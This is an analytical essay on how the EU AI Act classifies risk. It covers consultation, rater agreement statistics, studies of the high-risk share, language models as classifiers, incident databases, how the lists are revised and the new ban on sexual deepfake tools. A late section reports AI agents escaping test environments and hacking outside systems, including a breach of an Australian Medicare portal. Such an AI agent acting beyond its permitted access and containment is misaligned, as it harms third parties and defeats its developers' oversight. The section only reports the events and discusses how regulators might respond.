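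Regulators should not simply copy survey results into law. Most respondents have little idea how often a tool that ranks job applicants makes mistakes, and people can pay more attention to a familiar danger than to a serious one. Still, a risk rating depends on both how often the tool wrongly rejects people and how bad it is to lose a fair chance at a job. Testing can measure the first, but the second is partly a value judgement, and AI experts have no special authority over that.

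### What consultation is good for

The main argument for consultation is that officials do not know every product or every way it can hurt someone. Without the actuaries, the Commission might not have considered how an insurance claim compares with an insurance price. Homo Digitalis supplied a case that two parts of the Act seem to cover in incompatible ways. Respondents with very different aims also sometimes find the same fault, which is better evidence of a real flaw than ten similar letters from one industry. BSA and DIHK both complained that "material influence" is too vague, and Del Pozzo Schneider and Pandit had raised the general problem of undefined terms a year earlier.

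People who share their knowledge in a consultation also tend to be asking for something. The company that sells the applicant-ranking tool knows more about it than anyone at the Commission does, but it also saves money if the tool escapes the high-risk class. A trade association can spread the cost of a detailed reply across its members, while rejected applicants have no association to reply for them.

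Replies from about 23 citizens, in a union of some 450 million people, give only weak support to the claim that consultation also makes rules more legitimate. A stronger argument for consultation is that publishing a draft exposes it to criticism before it takes effect, and even a small group can point out a mistake that everyone else missed, as Homo Digitalis did with a handful of staff.

For consultation to work, people need to see how their arguments were handled. The AI Office promised to publish a summary of the 2025 responses, using aggregated data and without quoting respondents directly. These totals can show how many people wanted a change, but not whose arguments the Commission accepted or why. When US federal agencies make binding rules, they must respond to the significant comments they receive. The Commission could do the same for its guidelines by publishing a table of the main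 requests, who made them, and why it accepted or rejected each one. This would take officials some time, but it would make lobbying easier to trace, and a group whose request was rejected would know which argument to answer next.

That would not bring in people who never reply. The Commission could recruit a panel by lot, or pay people who have recently applied for jobs to spend a day on the examples in the employment section. They could say how much it matters to them that a person reads an application before it is rejected, and whether a chance to apply again next year makes up for a wrong decision now. The Commission would not need to ask them whether a program performs a "narrow procedural task".

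## Tests of consistency and the share of systems in each class

Providers will have to decide whether a program performs a "narrow procedural task", and the rule works only if different providers would usually classify the same program the same way. Validating a risk class means checking whether people agree on which systems belong in it, whether their answers match experts' answers, and whether systems in it do more harm than systems outside it.

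A class can pass one of these checks and fail another. Two recruiters might agree that the applicant-ranking tool is not high-risk because an official makes the final choice, and both would be wrong under the EU AI Act. Two lawyers might correctly agree that a café's software for ranking six applicants is high-risk, although it can do little harm. Checking a class against harm requires records of how systems have affected people, while checking agreement and accuracy requires only descriptions of systems and people willing to classify them.

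### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of systems that two people put in the same class. It is misleading when most systems belong in one class. Suppose two raters each classify the same 100 systems:

| | Rater B: low-risk | Rater B: high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: low-risk | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: high-risk | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

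They agree on 80 systems, which sounds good. But if each had handed out 80 low-risk labels and 20 high-risk labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For these raters, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa is low here because, as the table shows, rater B calls half of the 20 systems low-risk that rater A calls high-risk. The provider of one of those systems could avoid the high-risk duties by finding a different rater.

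Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on the mix of systems. If each rater had called 50 of the 100 systems high-risk and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.6. A researcher can therefore get a higher kappa by testing a balanced sample instead of a realistic one. Publishing the whole table helps readers see which class causes the disagreement.

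### People as classifiers

*Classifying AI Systems* (2021) reports an early test in which CSET compared frameworks for describing AI systems rather than legal classes. CSET used more than 1,800 classifications to look for features that make a framework easier for people to use. The OECD ran its own trial that year, and most of the criteria it then marked as hard to answer reliably were technical. Outsiders often can't tell how a system's model works, even when they can tell whom the system affects.

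That seems to favour the EU AI Act, which relies mainly on a system's purpose, but practitioners find the Act's questions hard too. *Self-Service or Not?* describes a study by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, in which 78 employees of one very large company classified AI systems under the final text of the Act. The employees answered a fixed series of questions in a web tool, which worked out the class from their answers. Two legal experts had checked its logic. The researchers watched 11 employees use the tool, then recorded how the other 67 used it on their own.

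Some of the employees could not tell whether their software was an AI system. The term "safety component" also caused confusion because the Act defined it differently from other EU laws, including the Machinery Regulation. An engineer who knew the machinery definition could apply it to the Act and get the wrong class without noticing. The Digital Omnibus has since rewritten the Act's definition, so this finding about the term may be out of date. Several people also misread the questions about banned practices because they thought about how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for. For example, one system detected fights on trains from live video, and someone who made this mistake might wrongly report a banned practice because a customer could use such software to identify passengers.

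Of the 67 employees who worked alone, 21 found particular questions difficult. Nine of them named the question of whether another EU law covered the product and required an outside check. To answer it, an employee has to know the scope and procedures of about 20 product laws. A recruiter classifying the applicant-ranking tool could avoid this problem because the tool is not part of a regulated product, but the maker of a warehouse robot could not.

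The study was designed to find out where people struggle, not how often they reach the right class. Ten of the 11 employees in the observed group answered a follow-up survey, and half of those who gave an opinion felt confident using the tool without help. Confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, because an engineer can apply the wrong definition of "safety component" and still feel confident. The employees also worked on different systems, so the results cannot show whether two of them would have classified the same one alike. Nor can the variation that FedScoop found in US agencies' inventories show whether two agencies would classify the same system alike, since each agency was classifying its own AI.

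Hanif and colleagues had earlier tested accuracy directly, using a decision tree based on a draft of the Act. People without legal training classified cases faster and considerably more accurately with the tree than without it. This is encouraging for small companies that cannot afford a lawyer, although the draft was simpler in some respects than the final law.

A decision tree makes everyone answer the same questions in the same order, but mistakes can still add up. If the right class depends on five answers, and a person has an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all five right is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. At 90 percent per answer, it falls to 59 percent. The chance of reaching the right class would be somewhat higher because some mistakes don't change the class. For example, someone who ticks two listed uses when only one applies still ends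 up in the high-risk class.

### Estimates of the high-risk share

The number of high-risk systems matters because the duties are expensive. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, cites a 2021 estimate for the Commission that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. At the lower figure, a market of 1,000 such products would face first-year costs of €10.8 million if 5 percent were high-risk and €54 million if 25 percent were. Authorities would also need more staff to supervise more high-risk systems.

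In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. It made this estimate before the law was final.

Two German studies tried to count the AI systems in each risk class. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) worked with experts in computer science and law to classify AI products and projects from a German online directory under the Commission's April 2021 proposal. About 30 percent of the systems would have been regulated in some way, and the rest were low-risk. The researchers warned that the directory was not representative, and found that it was often unclear whether a provision applied.

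In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 company systems under a draft of the Act. It rated 18 percent high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, but could not classify the other 40 percent, so the true high-risk share of the sample was between 18 and 58 percent. The unclear 40 percent is probably the most important result for a company planning its budget, because even specialists could not say which rules applied to those systems.

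The next count covered the European Union's own administration. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who enforces the AI Act within EU institutions, ran a voluntary exercise in which the institutions reported their own systems. *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies* (2025) gives the preliminary results. The final Act was in force by then, but the Commission had not yet published its draft guidelines on the high-risk class.

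Even the total number of systems is uncertain. EDPS's *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) refers to more than one hundred systems in use or under development. An article by the Supervisor in the EU court of auditors' ECA Journal (2026) gives a total of around 186, including planned systems. The two figures are compatible, but ten high-risk systems would be 10 percent of 100 and about 5 percent of 186. Many of the systems were still pilots or under development, so some may never affect anyone.

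The high-risk uses were concentrated in security and justice and in recruitment, but the EDPS found that the institutions reported little profiling among the systems that might fall under Annex III. This is surprising because software that assesses job applicants usually profiles them. Perhaps the institutions mostly used simpler tools, such as programs that organise CVs, or understood "profiling" more narrowly than the Commission does. The mapping also covered exemptions claimed under the Article 6(3) filter, which are not available for systems that profile people, so the definition an institution uses can affect its view of its duties.

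Before the ban on certain practices took effect in February 2025, the Supervisor asked the institutions to check whether they were using any banned AI. None reported a case, according to *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech Wiewiórowski (2026) gave as Supervisor. This is only partly reassuring, because the institutions were judging themselves and an official who misunderstood a ban would, in good faith, have reported nothing.

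The largest count so far, by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, covers 628 German AI startups. Five language models proposed a class for each use that a startup offered, and two human reviewers checked the results. The Institute used the final Act but finished before the Commission published its draft guidelines. It left out 69 startups whose products it could not classify. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4 percent) were high-risk, 147 (26.3 percent) had only transparency duties and 270 (48.3 percent) were low-risk. It found no banned systems, but companies are unlikely to advertise such systems on their websites.

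The high-risk startups were concentrated in health, transport and human resources. Among 111 startups that built generative AI, 12.6 percent were high-risk, but 59.5 percent had transparency duties. As more products include a chatbot, regulated startups may more often have to label their output than undergo a conformity assessment.

### Why the shares cannot be compared directly

| Source | What it covered | Who classified | Version of the law | Result |
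|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's impact assessment | AI applications in general | The Commission, as a forecast | Its 2021 proposal | 5–15% high-risk |
| Hauer and colleagues | Products and projects in a German directory | Experts in computer science and law | 2021 proposal | About 30% regulated |
| appliedAI | 106 systems used by companies | appliedAI | A draft | 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk, 40% unclear |
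| EDPS | Systems at EU institutions | The institutions | Final Act, before the draft guidelines | High-risk uses mostly in security, justice and recruitment |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | 628 German startups | Five language models and two reviewers | Final Act, before the draft guidelines | 25.4% of 559 startups high-risk |

The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the share of high-risk startups is well above the Commission's estimate and recommends that the Commission revisit that estimate. But the Commission was estimating a share of applications, while the Institute counted startups and classified each by its riskiest use. That method is reasonable for estimating how many companies will face the high-risk duties, but it gives a higher percentage than counting applications would.

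The Institute found 2,451 uses among the 628 startups, or about four each. Suppose every startup has four uses and each use has a 7 percent chance of being high-risk, independently of the others. The share of startups with at least one high-risk use is then:

1 − 0.93^4 ≈ 25 percent

The Commission's estimate that 5 to 15 percent of applications are high-risk could still be right. A share of 7 percent could produce almost exactly the Institute's result. In practice, a startup's products tend to resemble one another, which would make the share among applications higher than 7 percent. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, the share would be about 6 percent. If all their uses were high-risk, it might be about 25 percent.

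Hauer and colleagues' 30 percent includes every system with duties under the proposal, so it is not comparable with the 25.4 percent. The comparable figure for the startups, which also counts those with transparency duties, is 51.7 percent. Some of the increase may reflect the spread of generative AI, and some may come from changes to the law or from the choice of companies.

Unclear cases also affect the result. The high-risk share would be 33.6 percent (211 out of 628) if all 69 unclassified startups were high-risk, and 22.6 percent if none were. One of the 69 sold software that predicts how batteries will perform. Its class depends on whether the software has a safety function, which was unclear from the startup's website. Another sold motion tracking to sports organisations and clinics, and the reviewers could not tell whether it could also identify people.

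The reviewers did not consider the Article 6(3) filter because there was no official guidance on it at the time. They would therefore have counted a startup as high-risk even if its only listed use was a program that finds free times for job interviews, although such a program is normally exempt. This raises the high-risk share. The Institute did not expect the Omnibus to materially affect its results, because it understood the changes as affecting only the dates. But a few startups that make software for machines or vehicles may need to be reclassified under the new definition of a safety component.

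The choice of companies matters at least as much. Startups joined the Institute's list by applying or being nominated, often by an investor. They had to be less than ten years old and either have AI at the core of their business or use it significantly. The list would therefore exclude a bank that has scored loans with software for 20 years, or a manufacturer that uses AI only to sort its invoices. Nobody knows whether adding such companies would raise or lower the high-risk share.

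For public bodies, the share of systems classed as high-risk depends on whether the total includes software that is not AI. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* argues that the Act's duties will reach only a very small part of the automated systems that public authorities use. Suppose a ministry has 100 automated systems, including 20 AI systems, five of which are high-risk. High-risk systems then make up 5 percent of its automated systems but 25 percent of its AI systems. Opponents of the Act could cite the 25 percent as evidence of overregulation, while supporters of stricter rules could use the 5 percent to argue that the law misses most automated decisions.

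Some systems are also difficult to count. EDPS describes "hybrid" cases in which member states supply the data and an EU body runs the system. A survey could count such a system once, or once for each country that uses it.

These percentages count products, so they do not measure how much of the population's exposure to AI comes from high-risk systems. A ranking tool that one café uses counts the same as one that a thousand employers use. If the few high-risk products in a sample were also the most widely used, a 5 percent share could still account for most of the important decisions that AI affects. It would be better to count the people each system assesses in a year, but startups' websites rarely give that number.

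### Language models as classifiers

The startup study is also a test of whether language models can classify AI systems. The process had four steps:

1. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each startup and described its products, including their purpose, sector, users and level of autonomy.
2. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, each read a summary of the Act's rules and chose a class for every product, with reasons.
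3. The class with the most votes won. In a tie, the lower class won.
4. Two human reviewers checked the result and changed it if they thought the models were wrong.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe then compared the models' choices with the final classes:

| Final class | Models chose high-risk | Models chose transparency duties | Models chose low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
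| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models matched the final class for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6 percent. Chance agreement would have been about 35 percent, so kappa is 0.84, well above the 0.375 for the two raters in the earlier example. However, in 49 of the 58 mismatches, the models put a low-risk startup in the high-risk class. Without the reviewers, the study would have reported a high-risk share of 35.2 percent instead of 25.4 percent.

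This kind of mistake makes a company pay for unnecessary compliance work. Missing a high-risk system would leave people without protection. The table shows no such misses, as the reviewers never moved a startup up into the high-risk class. But the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own, and may have accepted a plausible explanation of why a product was low-risk without looking for the detail that would change its class. The table therefore can't rule out that the models missed some high-risk products and nobody noticed.

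The Institute says it chose a simple review because it wanted a rough map of the market rather than regulatory certainty. That is a fair choice for the purpose, but the 89.6 percent therefore measures how often reviewers accepted the models' answers, and it is probably higher than the share of answers that independent experts would have agreed with. The two reviewers discussed their disagreements and settled on the most reasonable class, but the Institute doesn't report how often they disagreed, which would have been a useful test of the law itself.

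If five models each choose correctly between two classes 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time. The gain from voting is smaller here because all five models read the same description, which another language model had written from a company's marketing. If the description of a scheduling program leaves out that it uses employees' personal characteristics, all five models are likely to make the same mistake, which voting would not correct.

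A system's risk class can depend on a single detail missing from its description. The Institute suggests that shift-planning software might be low-risk if it plans around expected customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it plans around the characteristics of individual employees. Likewise, software that predicts when factory machines need maintenance may be lower-risk, while the same method applied to wind turbines may fall under critical infrastructure. The applicant-ranking tool would be much easier to classify, since ranking applicants would be part of its description.

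All five models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes in applying the rules, but they still could not supply facts missing from a website. A model that asks the provider questions, such as what data the shift planner uses, would have a better chance of classifying the system correctly. The result would then depend on the provider's honesty, as self-classification under the Act does.

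The models' results would also look worse in a market with fewer high-risk systems. They wrongly flagged 55 of the 417 startups that were not high-risk, or about 13 percent. If an authority used them on 1,000 systems, of which 100 were high-risk (the middle of the Commission's range), they would wrongly flag about 119 of the other 900. Even if they also found all 100 high-risk systems, more than half of the flagged systems would be false alarms. Overall accuracy would then be about 88 percent, slightly below the 90 percent from labeling every system as not high-risk, which would miss all 100.

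A first filter can still be useful if people check what it flags, because reviewing 219 systems takes much less time than reviewing 1,000. An authority might try this on the systems in the EU database that providers have declared exempt under Article 6(3), to find recruitment tools that seem to rank people. But the database entries no longer include the provider's reasons, so the models would do better with the full assessments.

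### Testing the rule with the same cases

In a stronger test of the EU rules, providers, deployers and officials from several countries would classify the same set of systems. Each would get a full technical description and choose a class before seeing anyone else's answer. A panel of lawyers would classify the systems separately to provide the expert answers. The examples in the Commission's draft guidelines would be suitable material, though the organisers would have to change the details so that nobody could look up the answers.

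The scores would depend heavily on the choice of cases. Suppose people classify obvious cases correctly 98 percent of the time and borderline ones 50 percent of the time. On a test with 90 obvious cases and 10 borderline ones, they would score about 93 percent. With 50 of each, they would score 74 percent. The organisers should therefore report the two kinds of case separately, because a high overall score could hide that people were guessing about the systems most likely to end in a dispute.

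It would also help to record the answer to each question as well as the final class. Suppose 20 officials all agree that a CV database puts the "best matches" first, but split evenly on whether this materially influences who gets an interview. The Commission would then know that the problem lies in the phrase "materially influences", not in how well the officials understood the software. If the lawyers on the panel also split evenly, more training for officials would not resolve the disagreement, and the Commission would have to define the phrase more clearly.

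## Recorded harm and the revision of categories

Even if all 20 officials agreed that the CV database is high-risk, the category itself might be badly defined. Records of harm could reveal this mistake, and a regulator would then need a way to correct it.

### Incidents, hazards and serious incidents

Perset and Aranda define AI incidents, which involve actual harm, and AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. They also define a "serious AI incident" as one that involves death; serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment; serious violations of rights; or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

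Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in similar terms but leaves out harm to communities. It also includes any breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, serious or not. If the applicant-ranking tool put one qualified person last because of a disability, that would probably be a serious incident under the Act, but perhaps only an ordinary incident for the OECD. If the provider found the same fault in testing, before the tool had ranked any real applicants, the OECD would call it a hazard and the Act would not require a report.

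Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure is disrupted. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* describes the duty as an early warning system. For the systems listed in Annex III, the duty will start only in December 2027, when the rules that make them high-risk begin to apply. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reports will go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them. The reporting duty doesn't cover unlisted systems, so regulators can't use the official records to show that an unlisted use does more harm than a listed one.

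### What the public databases record

For now, researchers rely mostly on databases built from news reports.

| Database | How an event gets in | Size | How it describes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports, and editors review them and search for more | Incident numbers up to 1470 by April 2026 | Several sets of categories |
| AIAAIC repository | Editors collect cases from the media | More than 2,200 | 9 kinds of harm with 69 subtypes |
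| OECD monitor | Language models sort clusters of news articles | About 19,565 in December 2026 | Type and severity, labelled by a language model |

The AIAAIC figures come from *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). The databases overlap, so *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged duplicate records from all three before analysing 1,901 incidents.

The OECD's total is the largest partly because it includes events in which nobody was hurt. On 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a warning by Elon Musk about human extinction as a hazard, with death as the type of harm. It also labelled a Dutch company's copyright claim against OpenAI an incident, although no court had ruled on it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated,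 and the OECD does not independently verify the underlying news reports.

The most detailed grading of harm uses cases from the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to summarise an incident and identify the harms. The model then rates their severity in a separate step, without seeing the articles' commentary, because that commentary had led to misclassifications. The tool began with ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy, and the MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the results, now uses 13. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses data in which the ratings run from 0 to 5. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 percent of incidents, which is a large error on a six-value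 scale.

Of the 1,498 incidents in those data, 567 involved malicious actors and only 24 fell under socioeconomic and environmental harms. The low count does not necessarily mean that societal harm is rare, because a gradual harm, such as the loss of accountability in benefits offices, may never become a news story the way a deepfake scam does.

### Incidents by legal class

The MIT AI Risk Repository also uses a language model to assign each recorded incident to a class in the AI Act. It puts 5 percent in the banned class and 26 percent in the high-risk class, which leaves 69 percent outside both. An earlier version of its *AI Incident Tracker* put 3 percent in the banned class and 35 percent in the high-risk class. New incidents may explain part of the change, since systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of all reported incidents and many of these are not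 high-risk. Changes to the classification tool may also explain part of it.

High-risk systems account for 26 percent of recorded incidents, but whether that supports the high-risk class or counts against it depends on what share of AI systems are in the class. If 10 percent are high-risk, the middle of the Commission's forecast, then high-risk systems have about three times as many recorded incidents per system as the rest. If the share is 25.4 percent, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe found among German startups, the rates are almost equal.

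*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a larger dataset, groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. A language model proposed labels for 2,285 of these incidents, including the AI Act class, and two experts reviewed each one. The experts' agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.74), though seeing the model's proposals may have helped them to agree. Zhang and colleagues trained models on most of the labelled incidents and tested them on the rest. The model they chose to label the whole dataset got the timing of the harm right for 94 percent of the test incidents but the legal class for only 54 percent. With that error rate, its totals for each class are of little use for checking the law.

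### What a count of incidents leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use a kind of system, how often a use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report it. Multiplying them gives the expected number of recorded incidents:

Recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose recruitment software scores a million applicants a year and harms one in 1,000, while an image generator handles a billion requests a year and harms one person per million requests. Each harms 1,000 people a year. If the press reports one in 500 of the recruitment cases and one in 20 of the image cases, a database of press reports will contain two incidents for recruitment and 50 for images. A regulator who ranked uses by recorded incidents would rank the image generator as riskier, although each use of the recruitment software is a thousand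 times more likely to cause harm.

Press coverage of AI incidents is uneven. In Zhang and colleagues' data, almost 30 percent of incidents had a single news report, while one had 151. The location of recorded incidents also depends on where editors look. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), a cluster of cases from Kosovo partly reflected an editor's research into local news around an election.

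A single entry can also represent one person or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries described one person each, but the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few summarised warnings or statistics about many users.

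They propose estimating use and harm separately for two periods and comparing the trends. If the press reports the same share of cases in both periods, the reporting bias cancels out. This is a good way to notice that a use is becoming more dangerous. It works less well for validating a class, because that requires comparing different kinds of systems, and there is no reason to expect journalists to notice unfair rankings as often as fake videos. For that comparison, authorities would do better to test samples of listed and unlisted systems themselves, for example by submitting matched applications to recruitment tools and matched customer profiles to home insurers' pricing software.

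### How the EU can change its lists

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess each year whether Annex III or the list of banned practices needs changing. Every four years, starting in 2028, the Commission must also consider whether to extend Annex III's eight areas or add new ones. The article requires the AI Office to develop an objective method for evaluating risk levels, which could fill the gap that Gasiola and colleagues found in the original law.

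To add a use within the eight areas, the Commission applies the criteria in Article 7. These include:

- how widely people use the system, and how autonomously it acts;
- harm it has already caused, or serious concerns about it, as shown for example by documented allegations to authorities;
- how many people it could harm, and how badly;
- whether people depend on the result or can opt out;
- whether the result is easy to correct;
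- the benefits of using it, and the protection that other laws already give.

Incident records are therefore a formal part of the procedure, and a regulator need not wait for proof in court. But Gasiola and colleagues note that comparing a new use with those already listed requires a risk assessment, so adding home insurance would require an assessment that was not done for health insurance.

The Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses significant risks and if removal would not lower the overall level of protection. A lack of recorded incidents would be poor evidence that these conditions are met. Recruitment software might have no recorded incidents because the duties on high-risk systems prevent harm, or because rejected applicants never learn that software ranked them.

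Changes to Annex III take the form of delegated acts. Under the EU text as amended in July 2026, Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this to six. The power to adopt these acts lasts until August 2029 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. It does not cover the bans in Article 5, which only a new law can change.

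The Omnibus did not change the uses listed in Annex III, and the Commission does not appear to have added or removed any since. The Commission also does not appear to have published the findings of an annual review, though the Act only requires it to send them to Parliament and the Council.

### The ban on sexual deepfake tools

The list of bans has changed through a much more political process. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. The Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act that January. The OECD also lists a lawsuit by New Mexico alleging that Grok's makers ignored repeated warnings and failed to put safeguards in place.

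Until then, the AI Act had dealt with such tools mainly through transparency duties, but labelling a nude picture as artificial does little to help the woman it shows. Parliament and the Council were already negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify and delay parts of the Act. The Commission's proposal had not changed Article 5, and Parliament and the Council added the ban. The European Union adopted the law on 8 July, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the scandal.

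It covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

1. The system is intended to produce such material.
2. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

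A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for this purpose. The ban on intimate images does not cover edits to an existing intimate picture that don't make it more revealing or explicit, such as changing the background.

The European Commission counts this as the ninth banned practice. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, counts ten in the same law because intimate images and child abuse material are covered by separate points. Counting ten has some merit because the legal tests differ. Consent can make an intimate image of an adult lawful, but it is irrelevant to abuse material.

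This ban is unusual because a general image generator can be legal with good filters and illegal without them, whatever its provider intended. The Commission does not let safeguards take a model out of the systemic-risk class, but here they determine whether a product may be sold at all, which gives providers a strong reason to build them. How good the safeguards must be is unclear. A filter that stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts would still let through 10,000 images if people made ten million attempts. The law calls for safeguards that "reliably prevent" such images, but its preamble also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing them.

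### Agents outside their test environments

Another group of incidents in 2026 has no similar fix. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

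Annex III probably covers none of this, because its classes depend on intended purpose and nobody intended a test agent to enter a health insurer's computers. The Commission could not solve the problem by adding "hacking" as a use, because no provider would declare it. The Omnibus mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes showing which technologies an assessment body is competent to check.

The systemic-risk class for models fits better, since it depends on what a model can do and requires providers to keep the model secure and report serious incidents. But the Medicare breach might not count as a serious incident, because it did not kill anyone or destroy infrastructure, and Australian patients' privacy is mostly a matter for Australian law. Under the OECD's broader definition, a breach that violated privacy law would be an incident, and an escape that harmed nobody would be a hazard.

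### The dispute over research

By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the AI Act's research exemption covered such testing. Article 2 of the Act excludes systems and models that exist solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service. An unreleased model in a laboratory seems to fit the second exclusion well. The lawyers could also argue that lawmakers wanted companies to find dangerous behaviour before release, and that regulating every experiment might discourage companies from looking for it.

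Yet the same article does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a working government portal is acting in the real world. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an escape would hardly qualify. A regulator might have a stronger case under the duties for systemic-risk models. At least one of these, the duty to notify the Commission, can begin before training. If an agent used a model that was already on sale, the argument that the model was only a research project would be weaker still.

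According to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. If it does, the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide where the research exemption ends. Lawmakers could settle the question sooner by keeping the exemption for contained experiments and ending it once a system acts without permission on computers outside the test.

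### How fast should classes change?

A slow procedure leaves people unprotected. The ban on sexual deepfake tools took 11 months, even with a bill already in progress and broad public anger. A new law started from nothing would probably take years, and AI agents can change a great deal in that time.

Frequent changes also cause problems. A company that spends a year preparing for a conformity assessment needs to know that its product will still be in the same class when it finishes. The EU has already postponed the start of the high-risk duties once, which favored companies that had waited over those that had already paid to comply. Quick revisions also tend to follow the news, so they have the same bias as the incident databases.

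The two aims conflict less if the Commission introduces duties in stages. When it has credible reports about an unlisted use, it could first require providers to report incidents and the number of people affected, which would be a small burden. After a year it could calculate an incident rate, which is not possible with the public databases, and decide whether the full high-risk duties are justified. Lawmakers would have to amend the AI Act to give the Commission this power. An immediate ban makes more sense than a year of reporting for uses such as digitally undressing children in images, where one case is enough to show the harm.
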